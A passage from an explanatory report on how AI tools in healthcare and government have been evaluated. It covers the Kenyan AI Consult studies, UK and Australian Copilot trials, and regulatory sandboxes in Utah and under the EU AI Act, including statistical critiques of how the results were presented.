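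The timing could also have hidden some benefit. About half of Penda's clinicians had just spent 11 weeks using AI Consult, during which the share of their visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35%. If some of them then joined the comparison group, they probably kept some of their better habits. The 14-day limit could have hidden some benefit too. If Njeri had sent the baby home, the trial would not have recorded a failure unless the heart defect had become apparent within those two weeks.

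### Why the two sets of figures point in opposite directions

The tool looks slightly harmful in the raw rates but helpful in the adjusted estimate. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but it probably arose because the two groups drew their patients from different clinics in very different proportions. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the tool group and 401 to the comparison group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 90 to the tool group and 585 to the comparison group.

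An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, with sicker patients | 24 failures in 800 (3%) | 8 failures in 200 (4%) |
| Clinic B, with healthier patients | 2 failures in 200 (1%) | 16 failures in 800 (2%) |
| Both clinics together | 26 failures in 1,000 (2.6%) | 24 failures in 1,000 (2.4%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients came from the clinic where failure was more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The trial's adjustment mostly compares patients within the same clinic and also allows for some clinicians having more failures than others, whatever tool they use.

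The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide. The estimates favoured AI Consult in 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The company study divided the clinicians within each clinic, which should have made this problem smaller.

News of the trial could leave readers with different impressions of the result. The University of Birmingham, one of the institutions that ran the trial, gave the raw treatment failure rates of 2.2% and 2.0% in its press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures. Both said the difference was not statistically significant.

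### Similar findings, different headlines

The two studies largely agree. In both, physicians rated clinicians' records more highly when the clinicians had AI Consult than when they did not. Both also found a small difference in patients' health that favoured the tool (in the trial, after the figures were adjusted), but the difference could have been due to chance. Neither study found a case where the tool's advice caused serious harm.

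The company study and the independent trial differ most in which results they put first. The company study's primary outcome was errors in the records, so its main result was a success. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) announced that clinicians with the tool "made fewer errors" and gave the patient results much further down. The independent trial's primary outcome was treatment failure, so its summary reported that the tool did not reduce it. In this case, independence seems to have affected the choice of primary outcome more than the data.

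Press coverage also repeated the company's version. In Kenya, Muriuki (2025) led *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds* with the error figures and wrongly said that the study had appeared in Nature Medicine. OpenAI and Penda had released it themselves, and the journal published the PATH trial a year later. The University of Birmingham's publicity for the independent trial also put the good news first, with a headline about better clinical decisions and the patient result in the line below.

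Better records and unchanged patient outcomes are compatible findings. In the company study, physicians found a treatment error in about half of all visits, while in the trial only about 2% of patients had a treatment failure. The two studies used different definitions, but the gap is so wide that most errors must have had no effect that a phone call two weeks later would reveal. Many primary care patients have infections that clear up whatever the clinician prescribes. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, made the same point in the university's press release.

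Patients' own reports are an imperfect guide too. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients given an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. Some patients may have been satisfied simply because they left with a prescription.

### How many patients would settle the question?

The trial's planners expected treatment to fail for 2% of patients without AI Consult, and designed the trial to detect a fall to 1%. This was ambitious, since a program that only gives advice would have to prevent half of all failures. The standard formula for the number of patients needed in each group is:

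n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With rates of 0.02 and 0.01, the formula gives about 2,300 patients per group, or 4,600 in all.

The planners multiplied the required sample size by 1.5 because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. They also allowed for losing 10% of patients. These adjustments bring the total to about 7,700, so the target of 9,000 left some margin.

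Now suppose the true effect is the 23% fall the trial estimated, from 2% to 1.54%. The gap between the rates shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.46, and because the formula squares the gap, the total needed rises to about 43,000 patients. With an effect of that size, the trial as run had only about a 30% chance of producing a significant result, so a null result was likely even if AI Consult was useful.

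Penda could not have reached 43,000 patients by enrolling for longer. The multiplier of 1.5 assumes about 90 patients per clinician, so a trial of that size would need nearly 480 clinicians, but Penda has little more than 100. Extra patients for the same clinicians would add less and less information.

Agweyu and colleagues give a higher figure, more than 100,000 patients, but for different outcomes. After the trial's safety board first met, PATH hired two outside academics to work out how large the trial would have to be to measure hospitalisation and death as well. Only about 0.4% of patients in the comparison group died or went to hospital, so detecting the same proportional fall in these outcomes would take more than five times as many people as detecting it in treatment failure. Mateen told NPR that about 139,000 people would be needed "to detect a meaningful difference", in NPR's words,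 but NPR does not specify the size of the difference or the exact outcome. On the trial's original assumptions, 139,000 patients would be enough to detect a fall of about 13% in treatment failure.

The trial stopped at its planned size. Agweyu and colleagues say this followed a discussion of cost and logistics among "the relevant stakeholders", whom they don't name. The decision was reasonable given the numbers, but it means the best available trial of AI Consult leaves its central question open.

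### Who controlled what

| | Company study | PATH trial |
|---|---|---|
| Main funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |
| Primary outcome | Errors in patients' records | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Judges of the outcome | 108 physicians chosen by OpenAI | Six Kenyan family physicians on an independent panel |
| Analysis | Penda and OpenAI staff | Statisticians in Kenya and at the University of Birmingham |
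| OpenAI's contribution | Money, staff and advice on the tool | Computing credits and technical advice for Penda |

OpenAI gave Penda in-kind support to develop and improve AI Consult. According to Agweyu and colleagues, Penda had chosen OpenAI's model before the company offered this help. Neither OpenAI nor the Gates Foundation had a role in the trial's design, data collection, analysis or interpretation, or in the decision to publish.

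Penda was more closely involved. Two of the trial's authors, Robert Korom and Sarah Kiptinness, hold stock options in Penda and were the lead authors of the company study. Korom helped to design the trial and prepare its data. Some involvement is hard to avoid, because outsiders need help to extract a clinic's records. Other people did the statistical analysis and judged whether treatments had failed.

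PATH is independent of OpenAI but not neutral about the tool. Mateen, the trial's senior author, raised the money for the trial and told NPR that he is working to bring AI Consult to health systems around the world, though he declared no financial interest. Despite his hopes for the tool, the paper reported an unwelcome main result, which he called "reassuring but also sobering".

No medical-device regulator assessed AI Consult. Kenya's regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that the tool was outside its scope. An ethics committee, two county governments and the national research commission approved the trial, but they were deciding whether the study could go ahead, not whether the tool was good enough for general use. For now, a clinic that wants to know whether AI Consult is safe has to rely mainly on these two studies.

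### Horizon 1000

The trial finished enrolling patients in July 2025, and Nature Medicine received the trial paper on 16 December. On 20 January 2026, OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) announced a programme with the Gates Foundation to bring AI tools to 1,000 African primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028, starting in Rwanda. The partners committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support. Nature Medicine accepted the paper on 2 June and published it that summer.

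The foundation that paid for the trial and the company whose model was tested announced a much larger programme before the results were public. The dates do not show what either knew about the results in January, or how much weight they gave those results. OpenAI did not mention either Penda study in its announcement, or say that Horizon 1000 clinics will use AI Consult.

OpenAI called the programme a "pilot initiative", and *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (Cullinan, 2026) put the word "pilot" in quotation marks. It is unclear whether the programme is a pilot in Jowell's stricter sense. The announcement says success will be measured by "what meaningfully improves care", but does not specify a primary outcome, comparison group or evaluator.

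Little public information is available about what has happened since. Africanews' *Rwanda to test AI powered technology in clinics* (2026) reported that Rwanda planned to test the technology in more than 50 clinics. Six months later, allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) repeated the target of 1,000 clinics but gave no results or count of clinics already using the tools. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025) describes a separate study that PATH started in Rwanda in July 2025. The AI system does not influence care in this "silent" trial, so the trial can test the quality of the advice but not whether patients benefit.

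### Should clinics wait for better evidence?

The first argument for going ahead is the low cost. In the trial, running the language model cost 4 cents per patient. If AI Consult prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, the model costs $8 per failure prevented. Spending on antibiotics was also about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, which would more than cover the cost of the model. But the researchers had not planned the antibiotic analysis in advance, and neither figure includes computers, training or support.

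Clinics also have few alternatives. Rwanda has one health worker for every 1,000 people, a quarter of the recommended number, according to Africanews. OpenAI estimates that sub-Saharan Africa is short about 5.6 million health workers. In July 2026, Bill Gates argued that health inequalities would deepen if AI reached Africa only after richer countries had benefited, according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026). Penda already had regular audits and feedback for its clinicians, so a weaker clinic might gain more from the same tool. Today's models are also much better than GPT-4o.

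The case for waiting is that nobody has yet shown that patients benefit. The safety evidence is encouraging but limited. The trial recorded 33 hospitalisations and deaths, and its reviewers linked none of them to AI Consult. But even if a study of 4,693 people finds no case of a particular harm, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,600. That rate would matter in a programme covering 1,000 clinics. Nicholas Okumu, a Kenyan surgeon and AI researcher not involved in the trial, told NPR that even approved AI "can still cause harm, so oversight has to stay active".

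Penda may also be an unusually easy place to use such a tool. It is a private, urban network that has kept electronic records since 2017, and its staff spent months adjusting the alerts. A rural public clinic with poor internet access could get worse results.

The money also has other uses. Horizon 1000's budget works out at $50,000 per clinic, so the 4 cents is a poor guide to what a programme costs. The launch came about a year after the US government shut down its aid agency, USAID (Adegoke, 2026, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*). The Gates Foundation has since committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI for health workers, farmers and teachers (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*). Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, told Bishop that savings from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from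 global health.

The case for going ahead is stronger if the programme also collects the missing evidence. A thousand clinics cannot all start on the same day, so the organisers could draw lots for the order and compare the early clinics with those still waiting. They would have to set this up before every clinic has the tools. The 139,000 patients that Mateen mentioned would be only 139 per clinic, though the organisers would need more patients in total if they assigned whole clinics rather than individual clinicians. Following up patients by phone would also cost money. But Horizon 1000 would have enough clinicians for a trial that Penda was too small to run.

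## What did governments learn from trials of office and coding assistants?

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It drafts documents, summarises meetings and searches the files that a user has permission to open. In the last three months of 2024, the UK government gave Copilot licences to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations. Three evaluations followed, and their headline findings are hard to reconcile. The Government Digital Service, which ran the trial across government, reported that users saved 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade found that users were satisfied, but it found no good evidence that they got more done. The Department for Work and Pensions, which continued its part of the trial until March 2025, estimated that users saved 19 minutes a day.

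In the Kenyan clinics, a company and an independent body put different outcomes first. Here, all three evaluators were public bodies assessing the same product, so the explanation must be what they asked and whom they asked.

| | Across government | Business and Trade | Work and Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,549 |
| Who got them | Staff of 12 organisations | About 70% volunteers, 30% chosen at random | Volunteers and people nominated by colleagues |
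| Who answered | 7,115 users | 300 users, who kept diaries | 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users |
| Basis of the figures | Users' estimates of minutes saved per day | Users' estimates, task by task, of time with and without Copilot | Time that users and non-users said they spent on eight tasks |
| Headline | 26 minutes a day | Small savings on most tasks, no robust evidence of higher productivity | 19 minutes a day |

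### One question about minutes saved

Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) bases its figure of 26 minutes a day on a survey near the end of the trial. Users picked a range for the time they saved on an average day, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The evaluators used the middle of each range, except the top one, which they cautiously counted as 60 minutes. Over a working year, 26 minutes a day adds up to 13 days. About 17% of users noticed no clear saving, and 82% said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot.

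The trial had no comparison group, and nearly two thirds of licence holders didn't answer the survey. Those people were probably less keen on Copilot. Only 2% of respondents had never used it, while usage records show that about 20% of all licence holders hadn't used it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who didn't respond saved no time, the average saving would fall to about 9 minutes. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the average depends on people who didn't respond.

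The Government Digital Service acknowledged that the savings were self-reported and that it could not tell how people had spent the time they saved. It also listed problems that may have lowered the result, such as late licences and the Christmas holidays, but concluded that these had not changed its positive findings.

### Diaries, and eleven people under observation

For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), the Department for Business and Trade had licence holders spend a week recording each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. They also noted whether they had used the output and whether they would have done the task at all without Copilot.

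Those last two questions changed the results a great deal. Suppose an official spends half an hour making a picture for a report that would otherwise have had none. The official might say that drawing it by hand would have taken two hours, and claim a saving of 90 minutes. The evaluators would count the half hour as time lost. The average result for generating images went from a saving of 1.5 hours per task to a loss of 0.5 hours, and the average saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours to 0.6. The saving on drafting documents hardly changed, going from 1.5 hours to 1.3. The adjustment may slightly understate the benefit, since some of the extra work could have been worth doing, but it accounts for time that the cross-government survey did not measure.

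The department then watched 11 people do short exercises, some with Copilot and some without, and an analyst marked the work without knowing who had used it. Three people with Copilot summarised two reports in under 13 minutes on average, while two people without it took nearly 42 minutes and scored lower for accuracy. In Excel, the Copilot users were slower (25 minutes against about 20½) and less accurate. Copilot users made slides much faster but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others scored 5.

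With groups this small, one slow reader could account for most of the difference between them, and the department advised caution about the results. It still concluded that the exercises followed similar trends to the diaries, and that bias therefore probably had little effect on the reported savings. That conclusion seems generous, because the Excel and PowerPoint results both conflicted with the diaries.

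The evaluation attracted attention for finding no robust evidence that the time saved had led to higher productivity. The evaluators also consulted six colleagues without licences, who had not noticed any improvement. But the department said that productivity gains were "not a key aim" and that it had collected little data on them, so the finding is not evidence that Copilot failed to raise productivity.

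The department warned against comparing its findings with those of other departments, but a rough calculation suggests that its users reported similar savings to those in the cross-government trial. Multiplying the adjusted saving for each kind of task by the number of times it appears in the diaries gives about 610 hours for the week. That is roughly 25 minutes per person per day for 300 people over five days, almost the same as the cross-government figure. The cross-government body made the minutes saved its headline finding, while the department also asked what that time had achieved.

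### Users and non-users

For *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions surveyed both Copilot users and staff without licences. Both groups reported how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information, so users did not have to guess what their day would have been like without Copilot. The evaluators also fixed their analysis plan before collecting any data and set a stricter threshold for statistical significance because they were running 11 tests.

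The estimated saving was 10 minutes before any adjustment. Adjusting for differences in grade, job, age, gender and health raised it to only 11 or 12 minutes, but also adjusting for people's interest in AI raised it to 19. The evaluators suggest that people who are keen on AI may spend longer on such tasks even without Copilot, perhaps because they like to polish an email, so a simple comparison would understate Copilot's benefit.

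This could be right, but the extra minutes rest on weak data. The department had no measurements from before the trial. It asked users about their initial interest in Copilot only after they had used it for months, and people who came to like it may have remembered being keener than they were. The two groups also differed most in their initial interest. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (very strong association), the link between having a licence and initial interest was 0.48, compared with 0.11 for civil service grade. The department recognised both problems and said that the way staff obtained licences could have led it to overestimate the benefits.

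The 19-minute figure is also in doubt because it looks like an average saving per task, although the department describes it as a saving per day. The estimates for the eight tasks range from 9 minutes for summarising meetings to 26 for searching, and their average is 19. Adding them up would give more than two and a half hours a day, which is hard to believe.

The department also asked users directly how much time they saved each day. About 30% said more than an hour, 33% said between 30 and 60 minutes, and 27% said less than 30. Applying the Government Digital Service's method to those answers gives about 37 minutes. Estimates of the daily saving for the same department's staff are therefore 10, 19 or 37 minutes, depending on the method. The 19-minute and 26-minute figures probably measure different things, so the 19 should not be read as a more careful version of the 26.

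### Fifty-six minutes for programmers

The Government Digital Service also tested two assistants that write and review code: Microsoft-owned GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini Code Assist. The trial ran from November 2024 to February 2025 with 2,500 licences on offer, according to the service's summary page, *AI coding assistant trial* (2025). The press release *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year* reports that staff took up about half of the licences, 1,100 for GitHub Copilot and 173 for Gemini.

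Users in a cross-government AI trial reported saving an average of 56 minutes a day. *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* (Markson, 2025) lists the weaknesses that the evaluators admitted. They had not tracked individuals between surveys, which made change hard to measure. Some minutes might have been counted twice because savings on different tasks overlapped, and optimistic users might have exaggerated. The survey answers are also hard to reconcile, because 65% of users said they finished tasks faster but only 39% thought they would be less productive without the tools.

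It was risky to rely on programmers' own estimates of how much AI helped them. In METR's experiment of early 2025, AI slowed experienced developers down. They were working on open-source projects they knew well, so the result may not apply to government teams. But it shows that a randomised comparison at that time could have given a very different result from a survey.

Officials described the trial's purpose in different ways on the day they published its evaluation. Markson reports that, according to the evaluation, the trial would not influence current or future procurement. But the organisers told public bodies in Government Digital Service's *Why you should use AI coding assistants in the public sector* (2025) that the trial's evidence would be the "backbone" of future business cases. The first statement may have been meant to reassure competitors that Microsoft and Google had gained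 no advantage in any particular contract, but the evidence could still affect procurement because departments use business cases to justify purchases.

### Australia's trial

Australia had tested Copilot earlier in 2024, in a six-month trial across its federal government. More than 2,000 participants from over 50 agencies contributed to the evaluation. Unlike the British evaluators, the Australians surveyed participants before the trial, although the number who answered fell from 1,556 at the start to 831 at the end. Some 69% agreed that Copilot made them faster and 61% that it improved their work. Participants thought they saved about an hour a day on summaries, first drafts and information searches, but only a third used Copilot daily, and up to 7% said that it added time to some activities.

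About 65% of managers saw an improvement in their team's productivity. Their assessments are closer to a measure of output than users' own estimates, but 61% of them could not confidently tell when work came from Copilot, so they may have had trouble judging how much it contributed.

Some participants worried that the public service would become locked in to Microsoft. iTnews' *Fed gov pays to access at least six AI suites* later reported about 29,000 paid Copilot licences across 67 federal bodies, more than 7,000 of them at the foreign affairs department. No other supplier had been given a similar trial, and iTnews thought this had arguably given Microsoft a head start. But agencies were also paying for several rival products, so the trial had not shut competitors out.

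### How ministers and Microsoft used the 26 minutes

The British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, presented the cross-government findings at a London conference on 2 June 2025. The press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, equates the saving to giving 1,130 people a full year back. That number assumes that all 20,000 licence holders saved 13 days each. A note at the end discloses that participants reported the savings themselves, but describes the figure as an average "across the full cohort of 20,000 individuals", although only 7,115 had answered.

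The same press release includes a story from a work coach "involved in the trial" who used Copilot to help a self-employed woman win bookings for her small business. The Department for Work and Pensions later said that jobcentre staff had no access to Copilot during its trial. The coach may have used another version of the product, but the story is not evidence from the trial that the department evaluated.

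Ministers told MPs in a written statement the same day, UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025), that the experiment had used a "robust methodology". They mentioned the 17% who noticed no clear savings, but not that the 26 minutes was the users' own estimate or that the experiment had no comparison group.

Microsoft published a near copy of the press release on its website, titled *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly two weeks*, and hosted the Government Digital Service's full report there. The company's UK chief executive, Darren Hardman, described the result as 26 minutes less on administration and "more time delivering what matters", although the evaluators could not establish how people used the time. Microsoft and the Government Digital Service then presented the findings in a joint webinar, and Microsoft called them "compelling" in its invitation, *Unlocking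 Government Productivity with AI*. Microsoft (2024) had already announced "productivity gains" among public servants in Australia.

Smaller numbers were just as useful for promoting AI. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports that when the pensions department published its finding of 19 minutes saved, Hardman said that Copilot "turns minutes saved into impact delivered". The department had measured time, job satisfaction and staff's opinion of their own work, but nothing about the people who claim benefits. Google said the coding trial, in which its product accounted for 173 licences, underscored AI's "transformative potential".

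### What departments bought

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, took part in the cross-government trial and later made one of the largest purchases. It began giving out 32,000 licences in October 2025 and planned to reach 50,000 in 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI*. *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* (Horton, 2025) reports that HMRC's pilot had projected a saving of two million hours a year. If that projection covers all 50,000 licences, the saving is 40 hours a person each year, less than half the total from saving 26 minutes a day. HMRC may therefore have adjusted its users' estimates downward, or expected many licences to get little use.

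In June 2026, NHS England announced that it would give Copilot to 505,000 staff (Constantin, 2026, *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*). It had run a separate trial with 30,000 people, in which the reported saving was 43 minutes a day.

The trade department, by contrast, withdrew its licences when the pilot ended. Users were disappointed, and some, especially those with disabilities, found it hard to readjust. In September 2025 the department was still assessing whether Copilot was worth its price and how it affected the environment, according to *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025). Of the three bodies, the department had the least favourable headline finding and was the one that stopped using Copilot while it assessed the product's value, although its evaluators had not recommended dropping it.

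The pensions department was already a customer before the trial. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of contracts, shows that the department paid £82,194, without competition, for a year's early access to Copilot from September 2023. In April 2025, nine months before publishing its evaluation of the paid version, the department opened the free version, which cannot search its own files, to all staff.

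Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any of these purchases were good value. In *Government Departments*, the minister Murray (2025) told Parliament that departments typically assess value through their own internal processes when they award a contract. A senior official who has run AI programmes in several departments said in Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* that "we're lacking good evidence" that the gains from Copilot justify its cost. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, plans to look again at whether the expected benefits of AI are appearing, according to Government Transformation's *NAO chief urges Whitehall to pair AI with cost transparency*. Its work could provide the evidence missing from the trials if it measures completed work as well as time saved.

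### Would outside evaluators have done better?

The evidence may be weak partly because of who collected it. The Government Digital Service ran its trials as part of a government drive to increase AI use in the public sector, so it had a stake in the results. An outside evaluator might have written a more cautious summary, and would have found it easier to object when ministers called the method robust.

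But a university given the same 7,115 survey answers would also have got 26 minutes. The trade department's own staff wrote its sceptical report on a product their colleagues wanted to keep. In Australia, an outside consultancy, Nous Group, ran 17 focus groups, but the evaluation still depended on how much time participants believed they had saved. The pensions department took advice from a professor at the University of Exeter and from the government's Evaluation Task Force, which may well have improved its analysis, but these advisers could not supply measurements that nobody had taken before the trial started.

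The trade department could have made a fairer comparison with little extra work. It had already drawn about 300 licence holders at random. It could have drawn another 300 staff at the same time, given them no licence and asked both groups to fill in the same survey. It would also have had to chase people for answers. Staff who were given a licence at random made up about 30% of holders but only 18% of the diaries, so even this group had largely selected itself by the end. The department found that they were as satisfied as the volunteers, but that finding is based on about 54 people.

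Measuring output is harder, though possible in some jobs. Suppose that caseworkers turn all of their 26 minutes into extra cases. In a working day of 7 hours 24 minutes, they would finish about 6% more. If caseworkers' weekly totals typically differ by 30% of the average (the standard deviation), the usual formula for comparing two averages gives the number needed in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 ÷ 0.06)² ≈ 390

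So a trial with fewer than 800 people, half with Copilot and half without, would have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. The government had 20,000 licences. It would have had to pick teams whose work can be counted, such as those that answer letters or process claims, and check that quality didn't slip. Nobody has a satisfactory measure for policy advisers, whose work is meant to produce good decisions or prevent bad ones. The best substitute is probably blind marking of sample work, which the trade department tried with 11 people.

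### When a survey is good enough

The case for quick surveys is that renewing a cheap licence requires less proof than approving a new medicine. If a licence costs £200 a year and an hour of an official's time is worth £25, the licence pays for itself by freeing eight useful hours a year, or about two minutes per working day. The purchase would still make sense even if users had exaggerated their savings tenfold, and a department can cancel the licence if it turns out badly.

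A quick, rough study of an assistant's current version may also be more useful than a slow, rigorous study of an old one. The pensions department published its more careful study ten months after its trial ended, by which time Microsoft had changed the product, and the models behind such assistants are far better now than in late 2024. The trials also taught departments things that a survey is enough to establish: staff learned more from teaching themselves than from formal sessions, neurodiverse colleagues were especially positive, and lawyers and policy advisers got less out of the assistants than people with a lot of routine paperwork.

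This is a good defence of what the trade department did with 1,000 licences, which it was able to take back, but a weaker defence of a roll-out to half a million people. At the invented price of £200 each, the NHS licences would cost about £100 million a year, and a randomised comparison among a few thousand of those staff would cost very little beside that. Cancelling is also harder once people have reorganised their work around a tool that most of them don't want to lose.

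The two-minute calculation also depends on the saved time being useful. In the pensions department's survey, 89% of users said they put the saved time into other tasks. Some of the trade department's users spent theirs on training or a lunchtime walk, which may be good for them but does not reduce a backlog of work. If Copilot makes a spreadsheet less accurate, as it did in the small Excel exercise, someone else may spend more than two minutes a day finding the mistakes.

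## Does a place in a regulatory sandbox work as a seal of approval?

In a regulatory sandbox, the public body is the company's supervisor, not a potential customer like the UK departments that tried Copilot. The company can therefore tell investors and customers that a regulator let it in. Firms in the UK's financial sandbox attracted investment more often than similar firms outside it, though researchers disagree about whether getting in was the reason. AI sandboxes are newer and have so far produced little evidence about whether the products in them are safe.

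### From application to exit

Most sandboxes follow similar steps, and Utah's is a good example because the state publishes much of its paperwork. Doctronic, an American company, has an AI system that renews prescriptions, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure. Its contract with the state is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The two parties signed it in October 2025, and the service opened the following January.

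A firm first applies, explaining what its product does, which rule blocks it and how it will protect users. Doctronic argued that prescription renewals are routine work and that delays lead patients to miss their medicines. It supported its application with a study of 500 online urgent-care visits, in which its AI and a human clinician agreed on the treatment plan 99.2% of the time. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study.

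The regulator then decides whom to admit and on what terms. Utah asked several doctors and pharmacists to review the list of drugs the system could renew, and removed some of the riskier ones on their advice, leaving about 190.

Next, the two sides agree a test plan. Doctronic's plan has three phases, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors check each one afterwards. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

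The first phase is a sensible precaution but a weak test of safety. If none of 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 80. Because a doctor approves every renewal, a lack of harm would mostly show how safe the AI and doctor are together, so how often the doctor disagrees with the AI is more informative.

The regulator also sets out which rules, if any, it will relax. In some sandboxes it only explains how existing rules apply to an unfamiliar product. Utah normally requires a licensed professional to authorise a prescription renewal, but it agreed for 12 months not to enforce its licensing rules against Doctronic's renewals or discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber. Patients kept their right to sue. Federal law is also an obstacle, but the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported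 that the US Food and Drug Administration had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

During the test, Doctronic must send the state a monthly report covering renewals accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints. Either side can end the arrangement at any time for any reason, and the company may ask to extend the test once, by up to a year. When the test ends, the company has 30 days to submit a written account of how people used the service and of any harm or legal action.

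To keep the sandbox from being used as advertising, the contract says it is not an "endorsement or approval" of Doctronic's technology by the state and bars the company from mentioning the agreement in promotional material without written permission. But the state promoted the partnership itself, in a Utah Department of Commerce press release titled *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, announces that the office "has approved a new pilot program" and adds further down that the state does not endorse any product. The two statements are consistent, since a state can approve a test without approving the product, but few patients are likely to notice the distinction.

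### What a firm gets from the EU's version

The European Union goes further by giving participation some legal weight. Under Article 57 of the EU AI Act, a firm and its national regulator agree a plan for developing or testing an AI system before it goes on sale. The regulator explains what the law requires, advises the firm on how to comply, and supervises the test. If the regulator finds a significant risk that can't be effectively reduced, it may suspend the test.

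The regulator gives each participating firm an exit report describing what the firm did, the results and the lessons learned. On request, it also provides written proof of the activities "successfully carried out". The firm may use both documents in its conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Assessors and market inspectors must take them "positively into account", with the aim of speeding up the assessment to a reasonable extent.

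This is not approval, because the firm still has to pass the assessment. But Article 57 does not distinguish between a favourable exit report and a critical one, and the firm chooses whether to rely on the report. An assessor would presumably not count a list of failures in the firm's favour, though the wording is generous.

Access to the exit report also depends on the firm. The European Commission and the European AI Board, which brings together the member states, may read it only if the firm agrees. It can be published only if both the firm and the regulator agree. The regulator's annual report on its sandbox covers incidents and lessons learned, and the public is entitled to see that report or an abstract of it.

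Participants get some protection from fines but remain liable for damage. Suppose a firm tests a program that sorts applications for rent support, and the program wrongly delays a tenant's payment. If the firm kept to the sandbox plan and followed the regulator's guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it for breaching the AI Act. The same applies to other laws if the bodies that enforce them helped to supervise the test. The tenant can still claim damages under the ordinary liability rules.

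Another advantage is that Article 59 lets a firm reuse personal data collected for a different purpose. The system must serve a substantial public interest, such as health or transport, and the firm must keep the data in a protected environment and delete them afterwards.

Much of this is still a plan. Each member state must have a working sandbox, alone or with others, by 2 August 2027. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026, postponed the original deadline by a year. Article 58 of the EU AI Act also requires the Commission to adopt common rules on matters such as who may enter and how sandboxes operate. The Commission published a draft in December 2025 that would make participation free for small firms and let regulators charge larger ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*. It had not adopted the rules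 by April 2026.

National regulators therefore had to design their sandboxes without them. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) warned that firms might deliberately choose the less strict ones. But Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026), using figures from August 2025, describes only a handful of countries, led by Spain, as running real programmes, so firms had few sandboxes to choose from at that point.

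The Act's main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Because of the delay, a country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day will give firms four months to test these systems before the duties begin.

### Do investors treat admission as an endorsement?

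The best evidence on whether a sandbox lends legitimacy comes from finance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, pioneered the regulatory sandbox in 2015. By 2021 there were 73 in 57 countries. Two studies of the FCA's sandbox examined whether firms raised more money after entering, and reached different answers.

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering the FCA's sandbox, and that their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. The FCA admitted firms in groups at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in fundraising among firms that entered with the change over the same period among firms that had not. A general boom in financial start-ups would lift both groups, so it could not explain the difference.

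The method accounts less well for the timing of applications. A start-up may well apply when its product is nearly ready to sell, which is also when it looks for money, so some of the increase might have happened without the sandbox.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, tried to separate the firms' quality from the effect of taking part. They paired each sandbox firm with a randomly chosen start-up from the same narrow industry and founding year. In simplified form, their model was:

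chance of raising money in a quarter = baseline + β × (firm ever admitted) + γ × (firm has already entered)

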